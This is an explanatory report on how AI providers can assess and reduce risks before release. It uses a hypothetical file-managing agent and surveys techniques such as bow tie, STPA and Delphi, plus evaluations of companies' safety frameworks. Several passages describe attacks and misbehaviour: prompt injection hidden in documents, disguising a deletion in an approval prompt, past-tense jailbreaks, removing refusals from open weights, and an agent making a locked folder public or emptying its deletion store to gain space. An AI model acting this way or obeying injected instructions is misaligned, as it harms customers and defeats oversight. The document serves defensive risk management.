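# Managing the risks of AI systems before release: what providers can do when the risks are not yet known

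## What managing risk before release involves

Ex-ante risk management means finding, judging and reducing harms before they can occur. In artificial intelligence it falls mainly to *providers*, the companies that develop an AI model or system and make it available to others, and they do most of it before release. Makers of aircraft and medical devices have done similar work for decades. The work is harder for general-purpose AI models, which write text and code, answer questions and operate other software, because nobody can list in advance everything people will use them for. Tests before release therefore cannot reveal every way a model will fail, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment guided by more than 100 experts. Providers still have to decide whether to release a model without knowing all its risks.

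### The terms, applied to a file agent

A company might train a language model and use it to build an assistant that manages customers' files. The *model* is the trained program, and the *system* is the model plus the parts that make it usable, such as an interface, filters and access to storage. This assistant is an *AI agent*, a system that uses tools and takes actions with little or no human supervision. When a customer tells it to free up some space, it sorts, renames, moves and deletes files.

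*Risk* is the likelihood of a harm combined with its severity. Filing an invoice under the wrong month might happen every week and waste a minute of somebody's time, while deleting the only copy of a firm's accounts might happen once in several years and ruin the firm. A *failure mode* is a particular way a system can go wrong. For example, an agent might delete the accounts because it treats two files with the same name as duplicates although their contents differ.

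*Risk assessment* means identifying risks, analysing their causes and likelihood, and evaluating whether they are acceptable. For the analysis, a provider can draw up a *risk model*, a step-by-step account of how the system's properties could lead to a harm, with likelihoods where it can estimate them. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that the agent wrongly deletes a file in 1 of every 1,000 clean-ups, and that the customer has no backup in 1 of every 50 such cases. Permanent loss then occurs in about 1 of every 50,000 clean-ups. A trial of 1,000 clean-ups would probably show a wrong deletion but almost certainly no permanent loss. The provider can use the risk model to estimate the likelihood of permanent loss without having to observe one.

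A *risk threshold* is a limit set in advance on the likelihood and severity of a harm. If the company tolerates one permanent loss per million clean-ups, its agent is twenty times over the limit. A *capability threshold* is a level of ability at which the provider must add specified safeguards before going further. The company might decide that once the agent can change who has access to a folder, every such change needs the customer's approval. Ability is easier to test than risk, but Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that a model's abilities are not a direct measure of the risk it poses.

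A *capability evaluation* tests what a model can do, especially in dangerous fields. In *red teaming*, people or programs try to make the model misbehave or break its safeguards. For example, a red-teamer might hide an instruction in a customer's document for the agent to email the whole folder to a stranger. Red teams with little time or access often miss faults, so a clean result is weaker evidence of safety than it looks.

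A *safeguard* is any measure that makes a harm less likely or less severe, such as a filter, an access limit or monitoring. *Residual risk* is the risk that remains once the safeguards are in place. If the company makes the agent ask before deleting, and customers catch nine wrong deletions in ten, the rate of permanent loss falls to 1 in 500,000 clean-ups. That is still twice the limit, so the company might also keep deleted files for thirty days. It could then write a *safety case*, a structured, evidence-based argument that the system is safe enough for a stated use, which might cover office documents but not hospital records.

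Many large providers also publish a *safety framework*, a policy on how they test for and respond to severe risks. Most focus on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and highly autonomous behaviour. Many of these frameworks would probably not cover the lost accounts.

The provider assesses the risks, adds a safeguard and assesses again until it either accepts the residual risk or abandons the release. Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024), in *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*, regard acceptance as arguably the hardest step for general-purpose AI, because it takes moral as well as technical judgement. AI providers mostly lack the agreed limits that older industries can look up in technical standards, and Gipiškis and colleagues think neither the safety team nor its managers should settle the moral part alone.

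### Four points at which a provider can still act

Before training, the provider knows its earlier models and its plans. It can still change almost everything, including whether to train the model at all, how large to make it, how to secure it and which data to use. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), a catalogue of practices for the most advanced developers, recommends testing earlier models at this stage to see how dangerous abilities grow with size.

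Some measures work best this early. Developers find it hard to remove knowledge from a model once it has learned it, so leaving material out of the training data can achieve what later corrections cannot. Results so far are mixed. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes filters that greatly reduced models' knowledge of topics relevant to biological weapons. One of these used less than 1% of the computing power of the training run, though it also removed many harmless documents. Another team found its filtering ineffective when it applied the method to OpenAI's gpt-oss. A provider may discover such a failure only at the end of a long training run, when starting again would be expensive. Filtering would do little for the file agent, because its dangerous ability, deleting files, is also part of what the customer is paying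 for.

During training, the provider can evaluate the unfinished model at set checkpoints, then pause or adjust the run. It can train the model to refuse certain requests, or to ask before deleting anything. It can also use adversarial training, in which developers construct attacks that make the model misbehave and then train it to handle them. Adversarial training needs specific examples of failure, so it mostly addresses failures that somebody has already found or imagined.

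The next decision comes before *internal deployment*, the use of a model by the provider's own staff or systems before, or without, public release. This decision is easy to overlook because outsiders can't yet see any change. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) explains that merely possessing a model can create risk, because thieves may steal it or employees may misuse it, and that testing before a public launch does little to prevent theft.

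Papers define internal deployment differently. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) treats it as deployment within the company that develops the system. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) defines it by the work the model does. It includes any model that a laboratory uses for privileged tasks such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining core infrastructure, even if the public can use the same model. This second definition is useful because a model's risks depend on the work it is given. For example, a file agent that can lose a customer's invoices could damage the provider's next model if it had write access to the training data.

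At this point the provider can choose which employees get access, which folders and tools the model can reach, what is logged, and which changes a person must review. Outsiders can test these arrangements. Charnock and colleagues cite David Rein, a METR researcher who spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. Legal duties are recent. According to *AI Behind Closed Doors*, governance of internal deployment still appeared to be absent in April 2025. California's SB 53 has since required developers to assess catastrophic risk from internal use and submit quarterly summaries.

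Just before public release, the provider has more evidence than at any earlier stage but less room to change the model. It can deploy, delay, restrict access or add safeguards. It might release the file agent to two hundred customers first, or release it to everyone but allow it only to read and move files, not delete them. The UK government's catalogue treats adding new tools or internet access as a separate stage with its own mitigations. This makes sense for an agent, because the ability to delete files changes the risk even if the model stays the same.

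There is no agreed method for choosing among these options. Ziosi and colleagues note that cost-benefit analysis works poorly when uncertainty is high and many of the harms are hard to price. Robust decision making, an alternative used in climate and disaster planning, involves testing each option against many possible futures to find one that holds up across them, but it is largely untried for advanced AI. Providers that delay a release may also lose customers to faster competitors.

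### What a provider can take back

How serious a mistake is depends partly on how the provider releases the model. The provider can *host* the model, running it on computers it controls while users send requests over the internet. Or it can publish the *weights*, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Anyone can then download the model and run it independently.

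The provider of a hosted model can add a filter, close an account or restore an earlier version for everybody at once. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI releases from 2025. When an update to GPT-4o made it flatter users excessively, OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not do this with the open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which had more than 3 million monthly downloads when Casper and colleagues wrote. Hosting sites can take a model down, which deters casual users but doesn't affect copies already on other machines. Anyone with a copy can also switch off any filter outside the model and remove the model's refusals through further training.

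For these reasons, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists testing open-weight models for worst-case misuse before release as a priority, including by deliberately retraining them to cause harm. OpenAI did some of this testing for gpt-oss and reported that the adversarially retrained versions stayed below its high capability thresholds. Publishing weights also has advantages, because outside researchers can examine the model closely and customers can run a file agent at home without sending any documents to the provider.

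Hosting a model lets the provider withdraw it, but this protection is limited. Withdrawing the file agent does not bring back what it has already deleted. And if someone steals a hosted model's weights, the provider is in much the same position as if it had published them, but without having prepared for it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no publicly confirmed case of such a theft up to December 2025.

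### Three kinds of unknown risk

"Unknown risk" covers situations that call for different responses. Sometimes the provider knows what the danger is but not how large it is. For example, a company may know that its agent could delete the wrong file, but not whether this will happen once in a thousand clean-ups or once in a million. More and better testing helps to answer this. If it does not settle the question, the provider can act as though the danger were large. In 2025, several developers applied stronger safeguards as a precaution because they could not rule out that new models had crossed a capability threshold.

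Providers also face failure modes that nobody has thought of. For example, if the file agent can't move a locked folder, it might make the folder public so that it can copy the contents. No test covers that until someone imagines it or it happens. Real examples can be just as odd. Researchers found that putting a harmful request into the past tense could get it past a model's safety training. Lists of known risks and databases of past incidents help people imagine more failures, but Ziosi and colleagues warn that lists can give a false sense of completeness. They also warn that incident databases depend largely on voluntary reports, so the databases over-represent incidents that attracted attention, and that they cannot contain an event without precedent.

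Other harms arise only from how people use a system at scale. Each clean-up may look fine in testing, but after a year of good service, thousands of firms could stop keeping their own backups, and one faulty update could then reach all of them in the same week. Testing the agent alone would not reveal this danger, because it depends on how customers change their behaviour. According to the UK government's catalogue, developers often discover a system's limitations only after millions of people have used it. One medical study provides some evidence of the gap between tests and use. Models with strong test scores still gave unsafe or ambiguous answers across more than 300,000 real interactions. The study does not separate the effects of scale from those of poor tests, but it does show that a good score does not guarantee safe answers in use.

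### Measures that need a named danger, and measures that do not

Some measures protect only against dangers the provider has already identified. A filter can block requests for help with nerve agents only because somebody has identified nerve agents as a danger. Similarly, the file agent's prompt before deletion does nothing to prevent folders from being made public. Such measures can be precise and place little burden on ordinary users, and a provider can test them directly.

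Other measures reduce harm without requiring the provider to identify it in advance. Limiting access means that a fault affects fewer customers at first, perhaps two hundred instead of two million. If people notice a fault, the provider can end it sooner by rolling back to an earlier version. Delaying release gives testers more time to find problems. A safety margin, which the UK government's catalogue describes as a lower buffer threshold, triggers action before the model reaches the level that seriously concerns the provider.

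Each of these measures has a weakness. A safety margin requires a measurable quantity, so it guards against misjudging the size of a known danger but does little about a failure mode nobody has thought of. Roll-back works only if someone notices the harm and it can be reversed. Delay achieves little if testers spend the extra month repeating tests they have already run. Limited access may hide the harms that come from scale, since two hundred customers who know they are in a trial will probably keep their backups. Releasing to progressively larger groups partly addresses this problem, provided the company monitors what changes at each step and is willing to stop.

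Providers usually combine measures of both sorts, which is called *defence in depth*. If a filter and a monitor each miss one bad request in ten, and their failures are independent, together they miss one in a hundred. They may miss more than that in practice, because a disguised request that gets past the filter may well get past the monitor too. Ziosi and colleagues call the evidence on how well such controls work severely limited, since many are recent and some have no sustained record in real use.

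That record has to come from particular decisions, which are hard to judge fairly in hindsight. A provider can act sensibly on what it knows and still release a harmful model, or act carelessly and cause no harm. Four questions help separate the quality of the decision from luck: what the provider knew beforehand, what it did, what the measure caught, and what it missed.

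## Ten risk assessment techniques borrowed from other industries

Engineers in aviation, nuclear power and similar industries have methods for finding failures before they cause harm. In *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, Koessler and Schuett (2023) reviewed these methods and picked ten for AI developers. They wrote for companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which aim to build systems that match or surpass people at a wide variety of mental tasks. They focused on catastrophes on the scale of several million deaths, but add that the same techniques can assess smaller risks. An easier example is the file agent, whose provider fears that it will permanently delete a customer's data.

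### How more than 100 techniques became ten

Koessler and Schuett began with IEC 31010:2019, an international standard that lists risk assessment techniques. They then searched guidelines and textbooks from finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories, and consulted risk management experts. This gave them more than 100 techniques, though the standard already contained most of the popular ones.

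To shorten the list, Koessler and Schuett dropped techniques that deal only with risks to a business and techniques that neglect rare but extreme events. They also dropped those that keep people reliable at routine tasks, because no mistake in a routine task at an AI company seemed able to cause a catastrophe. They dropped many techniques for hardware reliability for a similar reason. They would reconsider both groups if circumstances changed, for instance if employees had to oversee a dangerous system. A provider whose staff spend the day approving the actions of internal agents is arguably close to that point already.

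Koessler and Schuett favoured those remaining techniques that handle interactions between events, bring together people with different knowledge, or clarify future developments. They mostly preferred qualitative techniques, since nobody has good figures for catastrophes that have never happened, but they kept a few that produce numbers. They thought fault trees and event trees, which reduce an accident to chains of yes-or-no events, were too simple on their own. They judged how well the techniques suit AI, but did not measure how many failures each one finds, and they report no trial at an AI company.

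They graded their advice in three strengths: strongly recommended, recommended and, most weakly, encouraged.

| Step | Technique | What the team does | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify risks | Scenario analysis | Imagines several futures and looks for the risks in each | Recommended |
| Identify risks | Fishbone method | Works back from a harm to its causes | Recommended |
| Identify risks | Typologies and taxonomies | Sorts known risks into categories and looks for gaps | Strongly recommended |
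| Analyse risks | Causal mapping | Draws arrows between events to find loops and clusters | Recommended |
| Analyse risks | Delphi technique | Collects expert estimates over several anonymous rounds | Strongly recommended |
| Analyse risks | Cross-impact analysis | Estimates how each event changes the odds of the others | Encouraged |
| Analyse risks | Bow tie analysis | Maps the safeguards before and after an unwanted event | Recommended |
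| Analyse risks | System-theoretic process analysis | Asks how each command in a system could be unsafe | Encouraged |
| Evaluate risks | Checklists | Answers set questions before a common type of decision | Encouraged |
| Evaluate risks | Risk matrices | Ranks risks on a grid of consequence and likelihood | Strongly recommended |

In scenario analysis, a team often picks two driving forces and combines their possible outcomes. For the file agent, the forces might be whether customers keep their own backups and whether rival agents delete files without asking. This gives four scenarios. In the worst one, customers have no backups and the provider is under pressure to remove its approval prompt because rivals delete without asking. Koessler and Schuett caution that there is little evidence that scenarios made this way come true.

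A taxonomy can expose gaps because an empty category prompts people to look for risks that belong in it. When researchers at Google DeepMind paired the technical sources of an AI system's misdirected goals with the paths to catastrophe, they found combinations that nobody had described. Building a taxonomy is slow work, and Google DeepMind's taxonomy of language model risks had 23 authors. Koessler and Schuett want companies to maintain at least two taxonomies for catastrophic risks, since any single one will miss something.

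Causal mapping is quicker. People write down events, group them and draw the influences between them. In cross-impact analysis, experts also estimate how likely each event is by itself and how likely it becomes if each of the others happens. Software then generates scenarios from these estimates. The process can take months, and the simulations may neglect catastrophes because they tend to concentrate on likely outcomes. Koessler and Schuett found no empirical studies of the technique's accuracy.

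Checklists spread the work of evaluation beyond the safety team. For example, any engineer who gives an AI agent a new tool might have to say whether the tool can destroy data. A risk matrix helps managers decide what to tackle first, but the ranking depends on how finely the risks are divided. If one team enters "permanent data loss" as a single risk and another splits it into ten causes, each cause will look less likely and may rank too low to get attention. When likelihoods are too uncertain, the matrix can use ratings of the company's vulnerability instead. In either case, the company has to set its risk threshold separately.

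### Fishbone: from the harm back to its causes

To make a fishbone diagram, a team writes a harm, such as "the agent permanently deletes a customer's data", at the head of the fish and draws a bone for each broad category of cause. The team then asks "why?" along each bone until the answers stop being useful. In an aviation example, a team investigating a failed tyre finds that the tyres did not match because someone had replaced an old tyre with a newer version.

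A fishbone diagram for the file agent might have bones for the model, its tools, the customer, the storage and the provider's own organisation. Suppose the team starts on the model bone and asks why the agent would delete the only copy of a file, then asks why again after each answer. The agent deletes the file because it mistakes two files for duplicates. It makes that mistake because it compares only their names and sizes, and it can't compare their contents because the tool that lists files returns nothing else. The team has now traced the problem from the model to a fault in a tool, which it can fix before release.

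Under the organisation bone, the provider could find a different problem, which explains why no test showed a permanent loss. Testers worked on copies of a master folder, so they could restore anything, and nobody recorded which deletions would have been final for a customer. Running the same test more times would not have exposed this fault in the provider's evidence.

A fishbone diagram can show only causes that run in a line towards the head. It cannot show the loop in which good service leads customers to drop their backups, so that the agent's next mistake does them more harm. Koessler and Schuett warn that the method does not account for such feedback, which a causal map could show. The choice of head also narrows the search. A team asking why data disappear is unlikely to think of the agent that makes a locked folder public, because nothing disappears in that failure. And if the team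 draws no bone for other software working in the same folders, it will probably miss any causes there.

### Bow tie: the safeguards on either side

A bow tie diagram has an unwanted event at its centre, with causes on the left and consequences on the right. Preventive safeguards go between the causes and the event, and reactive safeguards go between the event and its consequences.

Suppose the event is "the agent deletes a file the customer still needs". On the left, the team lists the possible causes, which are a file mistaken for a duplicate, a vague request such as "clear out the old stuff", and an instruction an attacker has hidden in a document. Comparing file contents guards against the first cause, and asking for the customer's approval guards against all three. On the right, the team writes that the customer may lose the file for good, or that the deletion may spread through a shared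 folder to colleagues' computers. Keeping deleted files for thirty days protects against permanent loss. The blank space next to the second consequence makes it obvious that the team has no safeguard against it yet.

The drawing also shows how much depends on the approval prompt. In fuller versions of the technique, the team lists conditions that would weaken each safeguard. One such condition for the prompt is fatigue. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) notes that people who receive too many notifications become used to them. The thirty-day store is vulnerable when a customer asks the agent to free up space, because deleted files still take up space and the agent therefore has a reason to empty the store. A provider that spots this before release can withhold permission to empty the store.

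A bow tie diagram doesn't show how its lines affect one another. For example, an attacker might hide an instruction for the agent to delete a folder and describe the deletion in harmless terms in the approval prompt. The attack then disables the approval prompt, which the diagram shows as a safeguard against it. Koessler and Schuett see this omission as a drawback of keeping the technique simple, and add that a bow tie often makes existing knowledge explicit instead of producing anything new. Some finished diagrams also need protection, since an attacker could use them to find weak defences.

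### System-theoretic process analysis: four ways a command can be unsafe

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) looks for ways that parts of a system can combine to cause an accident even when each works as designed. The team first lists the losses it wants to avoid and the states of the system that could lead to them. It then diagrams who or what gives commands, what carries them out and what feedback comes back. For the file agent, the customer gives instructions and approvals, the agent issues commands, storage tools carry them out, and the list of files is the feedback. The provider's monitoring software can also suspend the agent.

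For every command, the team then considers four ways in which it could be unsafe. Applied to two of the commands, they might produce these answers:

| How the command is unsafe | The agent's command to delete | The monitor's command to suspend the agent |
|---|---|---|
| It is missing when needed | The agent leaves behind readable copies of a confidential file | The monitor does not react to 5,000 small deletions |
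| It comes in the wrong situation | The agent deletes the only copy | The suspension interrupts a move and leaves half a folder in each place |
| Its timing or order is wrong | The agent deletes the original before the new copy has finished saving | The suspension comes after the agent has emptied the thirty-day store |
| It lasts too long or stops too soon | The clean-up runs on into a folder that the customer has just added | The suspension expires after an hour with the fault still there |

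Next the team looks for causes. In an aircraft example that Koessler and Schuett take from the technique's handbook, wheel-speed signals may briefly read zero while the anti-skid system is working, and both brake controllers then act on wrong information about the wheels. Similarly, a colleague might edit a document after the file agent has read the folder, and the agent would then delete the new version as an unchanged duplicate, even though the model, the tool and the colleague all did what they were supposed to do. A bow tie could include this cause only if someone had already thought of it, whereas the question about timing leads a team towards it.

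Doshi and colleagues adapt STPA to AI agents and turn its results into rules that other software can enforce. Their example is a calendar agent that can list events, change them and send email. A user adds an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease, and the agent moves a work meeting that clashes with it and emails colleagues the reason. To anticipate such leaks, the analysts ask what each affected person values (here, privacy), turn each value into a possible loss, and work out which behaviour would cause it. They then write rules, such as a ban on sending anyone information that is private to others. The researchers checked a simplified model of the agent in Alloy, a language for testing logical designs. They quickly found leaks without the rules, but with the rules they found none in any sequence of steps up to a set length.

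A similar rule for the file agent would block every deletion unless a copy was already in the thirty-day store, and would keep the agent out of that store. The rule would work whatever the agent's reason for deleting, including reasons nobody had listed, so it would cover more than a safeguard aimed at one cause. However, somebody would still have to identify deletion as the danger.

Doshi and colleagues restrict the approach to agents with a specific task because precise safety requirements are hard to state for anything broader, which limits its use for general-purpose models. A provider can diagram the commands of its own file agent, but not those of every product that other companies will build on its model. STPA is also slow to learn and apply, and Koessler and Schuett found no standard way of using it. Its inventors claim that it finds more causes than other techniques, but this is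 disputed, and it may just find different ones. Koessler and Schuett suggest starting with a bow tie and keeping STPA for complicated problems.

### Delphi: two rounds of estimates

The Delphi technique is a way of asking experts for estimates without letting the loudest or most senior person decide the answer. Each expert replies alone and gives reasons. The organiser circulates the replies without names, and the experts can then revise their answers. The process usually takes two to four rounds.

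Suppose the provider asks five people how many clean-ups in every million will end in permanent loss during the first three months after release (the numbers are invented). They answer 2, 5, 20, 30 and 400. The median, or middle answer, is 20, which matches the rate of one loss in 50,000 in the provider's own risk model. The person who said 400 works on storage systems and explains that many customers treat a synchronised folder as a backup, although deleting a file in one place deletes it everywhere. In the second round the answers are 15, 40, 60, 80 and 300, and the median rises to 60.

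If the provider had stopped after one round, it would have had no reason to doubt its reassuringly low estimate. The estimate is now three times higher, and the provider knows to test what happens in synchronised folders before release. The highest answer is still twenty times the lowest, which shows how uncertain the panel is.

The panel answers only the question it is given, so experts estimating permanent loss would say nothing about folders made public. Their answers can also converge because they share a mistake. Koessler and Schuett cite research finding that, for known quantities and short-range forecasts, the technique usually beats both averaged individual judgements and unstructured discussion. For long-range forecasts, they found one study, on the American mental health profession over 30 years, in which participants judged correctly whether 14 of 18 scenarios would occur. Unprecedented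 events are harder to forecast, and outside experts may need confidential information that a company is unwilling to share. Koessler and Schuett still strongly recommend the technique, particularly before a release. Its results are informed judgements and should not be treated as statistical forecasts from test results.

### Can a team find what nobody in it imagines?

In each of these exercises, somebody had to think of the synchronised folder or the emptied store. An obvious objection is that structured brainstorming finds only what someone in the room can imagine. Potts and others tested a similar claim in a health service, well before current AI models existed.

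Potts, Anderson and colleagues (2014), in *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods*, ran two workshops on the same day about London clinics for patients taking warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. Each workshop had three pharmacists, an administrator and a software developer, all new to the methods. Both used the same facilitators and the same diagram of the clinics' work. One group listed 61 risks in two hours by answering "what if" questions about each step. The other listed 72 in six hours, including lunch, using a form of failure mode and effects analysis, in which participants consider how each step could fail, why, and how badly. Neither method is among Koessler and Schuett's ten, but both depend on the same sort of guided discussion.

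Less than half of each list appeared on the other. The lists also overlapped little with the risks that the service already knew about from incident investigations, staff interviews and board meetings. So people who knew the work well and had a diagram of it still missed most of what a matched group of colleagues found. An AI provider is in a worse position, because nobody can draw a complete diagram of how people will use a general-purpose model.

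Each method had only one group, so it is hard to tell whether the methods or the people made the difference. Potts and colleagues mention an earlier study in which two groups applied the same method to the same process and also found few of the same risks, so the people probably matter a good deal. If sharing facilitators had any effect, it would have made the two lists more alike.

As the objection says, each session is limited by what its participants can imagine, but that depends partly on what they are asked. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA's questions to an AI tool that helps engineers with safety analysis. The hazards include a call to the language model that never gets logged and a report emailed with unresolved errors. People asked in general terms what could go wrong with AI might well overlook such mundane faults. However, the questions cover only the commands on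 the diagram. If the file agent's developers don't realise that it can change sharing settings, their table will omit that command.

Koessler and Schuett call the ten techniques "by no means sufficient" for catastrophic risks and tell companies to also evaluate models for dangerous capabilities and tendencies. Because each technique has weaknesses, they mainly suggest using several together. A taxonomy can supply the branches of a fishbone diagram, the causes in that diagram can go into a bow tie analysis, and a Delphi panel can supply likelihoods for a risk matrix. Reasoning forwards from a scenario and backwards from a harm may also turn up different risks. For new and highly uncertain problems, they follow both the standard and Potts and colleagues in recommending multiple techniques and participants with varied views.

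The clinic study supports them, since its two lists together contained roughly 100 different risks or more, against 61 and 72 separately. It doesn't show how many risks both groups missed. Combining techniques also takes time, and it seems to be uncommon even in fields where mistakes can kill. Of the 62 studies in *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy*, 49 used a single technique and 12 used two. Koessler and Schuett add that organisations may find it easier and cheaper to run a workshop than to act on its results.

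### Searching by category

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) aims to make the search for risks more systematic. Probabilistic risk assessment traces the chains of events that could lead to an accident and estimates how likely and how severe the result would be. It became prominent during the Apollo space programme, and nuclear engineers use it to study how a reactor core could be damaged. It normally relies on failure records and on systems that engineers can divide into well-understood parts. AI models lack both, so the paper organises the search around a taxonomy.

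Assessors work through the system's capabilities and knowledge, what its tools and surroundings allow, and which parts of society or nature it could harm. For each item they carry out a *bottleneck analysis*, raising that item to its highest plausible level and holding everything else fixed. With the file agent, they might leave its skill unchanged but give it the widest permissions any customer could grant. The agent can then change who sees a folder, which makes the public folder missing from the fishbone much easier to find.

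They also look for harm from both competence and incompetence. An incompetent agent might mistake two files for duplicates, while a competent one might free up a lot of space by deleting records that the customer must keep by law. The competent agent would do very well in a test that measured space. Wisakanto and colleagues expect competence to cause the larger harms and consider it harder to assess, since there may be no error to detect.

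Assessors then examine items in pairs, because two harmless features can be dangerous together. Larger groups are too numerous to examine this way, since a taxonomy with 50 items would have 1,225 pairs but 19,600 groups of three. For these, Wisakanto and colleagues rely on threats that people already know or can think up. After listing the hazards, assessors trace paths forwards from the system's features and backwards from possible harms. They estimate likelihood and severity in broad bands, each spanning a factor of ten, for example, and write down their assumptions.

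One benefit should be finding what Wisakanto and colleagues call "unknown knowns", risks that people understand but the assessment has overlooked. The storage engineer's point about synchronised folders was one of these until it came up in the Delphi panel. For dangers that nobody is aware of or understands, they can offer only repeated assessment, exploration and a generous margin. They accept that nobody can list every way AI could cause harm, and they choose breadth over depth, so the analysis of any one path may be shallow. Assessors also have to add their own entries at the most detailed level of the taxonomy, so the last step still depends on their imagination. An experiment like the one at the London clinics, comparing matched teams with and without the taxonomy, would show how much it helps.

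Several difficulties remain whichever technique a provider uses. Ziosi and colleagues ask how risk identification can properly account for a model's tools, settings and users, since companies' frameworks concentrate on the model's abilities and tendencies. They also ask how to find dangers that arise from complex interactions, which methods designed for bounded and predictable systems capture poorly. Another difficulty is that providers assess a model early, but many harms appear only after other companies have built it into their products.

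To analyse risks, providers have to combine test scores, usage data, incident reports and studies of how much a model helps people do harm, but Ziosi and colleagues find no settled way to do this. Small changes in the wording of a prompt can alter a test result. There is little or no historical data on rare, severe events, and the limits of expert estimates in such cases are still poorly understood. A single score may also hide many interacting scenarios. Researchers have made some progress on cyberattacks by dividing scenarios into steps, estimating each one and building nine risk models. Loss of control over an AI system has no comparable record on which to base estimates.

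### What providers' safety frameworks commit them to

Koessler and Schuett assumed in 2023 that some companies already used some of these techniques, but expected gaps. The best public evidence since then is indirect. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, 2025, revised 2026) assessed the safety frameworks that twelve companies published after the AI Seoul Summit of 2024. It used 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria covered four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governance. A framework could score from 0 to 100% on each criterion, and a firm commitment earned more than a phrase like "we may consider". Two researchers scored the frameworks and two more reviewed the scores.

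Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with OpenAI at 33% and a median of 18%. Stelling and colleagues say the low scores may be natural for such a young field. They calculate that a company that copied the best existing commitment on every criterion would score 54%. Most of the twelve companies could therefore score much higher by adopting commitments that others have already made, but nearly half the marks would require commitments that none of them had made.

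Companies' scores for seeking out unknown risks were among their lowest. Stelling and colleagues looked for open-ended red teaming, in which testers hunt for kinds of harm that nobody has listed. A tester of the file agent, for example, would look for anything a customer would object to, not only for ways to trick the agent into deleting files. No company scored above 10%. Amazon and the technology company G42 indicated that red teaming might reveal new risks, and NVIDIA said it might test for emerging ones, but none described a process designed to discover them. No company clearly committed to using red-team findings to improve its risk models.

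Scores for risk modelling were a little better, with Meta at 41%, xAI at 31% and the others between 4% and 29%. Meta published scenarios such as an AI system carrying out a complete attack on a well-defended company network, and xAI set out five steps towards a biological or chemical weapon. No company published probabilities or severities for its risk models, so outsiders cannot check whether the companies are concentrating on the most important ones.

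These scores measure what companies wrote down, which may differ from what they do. Anthropic, for example, had described open-ended red teaming in a 2022 research paper, but the evaluation counted only commitments in the framework itself. A company can also do less than its framework promises. xAI released Grok 4 without a model card (a published summary of a model and its test results), despite its framework's commitment to share evaluation results. The scoring also involved judgement, and Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI had helped to write the framework of G42, which came third. Anthropic's score is for the May 2025 version of its framework, which the company replaced in February 2026. Stelling and colleagues conclude that without independent audits, outsiders cannot tell whether a company does more or less than it publishes.

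## Limits on acceptable risk: the 2024 proposal and its use

A provider that has estimated a risk still has to decide whether it is too high. Every company that releases a model makes this decision, even if it never writes down a limit. The company might, for example, accept a 0.01% increase in the risk that somebody obtains a biological weapon with the model's help. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) proposed in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that companies and regulators set such limits in advance, as regulators of aircraft and nuclear plants do. They also asked how far anyone could rely on these limits while estimates of AI risk remain poor.

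### Compute, capability and risk thresholds

AI companies and governments already use two other kinds of threshold. One limits the computing power used to train a model, and the other concerns what the finished model can do.

| Threshold | What it measures | What it is for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | The amount of calculation in training | Picking out models that need closer scrutiny | Only a rough guide to danger |
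| Capability | What the model can do in tests | Triggering extra safeguards or a pause | Leaves out who will use the model and how well their targets are defended |
| Risk | The estimated likelihood and severity of harm | Judging whether a release, or a capability threshold, is safe enough | Depends on unreliable estimates |

Compute is the easiest to measure, and a company can forecast it before training starts. The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on providers of models trained with more than 10^25 operations. But a large model might be harmless and a smaller one dangerous, so Koessler and colleagues would use compute to choose which models to examine more closely, and never to decide whether a model may be released.

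Capability tests measure risk more closely, but the same ability can do good or harm. A model that helps chemists design medicines might also help terrorists design toxins. The harm depends on how many people want to misuse the model, whether they can get access to it, and how well prepared society is. Suppose one provider sells its model to fifty hospitals and another publishes the weights of an equally capable one. Both would cross the same capability threshold but pose very different risks.

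A risk threshold is defined by the harm itself, including how likely it is. Koessler and colleagues found that companies mostly considered whether a model's abilities *could* cause a catastrophe, without considering how likely that was. A capability threshold that ignores likelihood can be too strict, for instance if the people who would misuse the model have no access to it.

### What other industries accept

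In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. A billion flight-hours is about 114,000 years of nonstop flight by a single aircraft.

The UK nuclear industry uses two limits for the risk that a plant kills a member of the public. A risk above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is "broadly acceptable". In between, the operator must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) by adding safety measures until the cost of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit. Under the same rule, the provider of a file agent might have to keep deleted files for thirty days even if the agent's risk was already below the upper limit, because storage is cheap compared with lost accounts. Critics say ALARP is vague and can encourage too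 much caution and discourage innovation.

AI companies cannot simply copy a risk limit from these industries, because the limits vary widely. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, the annual likelihood that regulators accept ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion. Some regulators are also especially averse to large accidents. Under the Dutch nuclear rule, an accident that kills ten times as many people must be a hundred times less likely.

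Few regulators seem to have derived their limits from a systematic comparison of costs and benefits. Maritime regulators attempted one. They took aviation's safety record, used the industry's revenue as a measure of its benefits, and worked out how much benefit should outweigh the risk of one death. This method would be hard to repeat for AI, because a scientific advance may be worth far more to society than the AI company earns from it.

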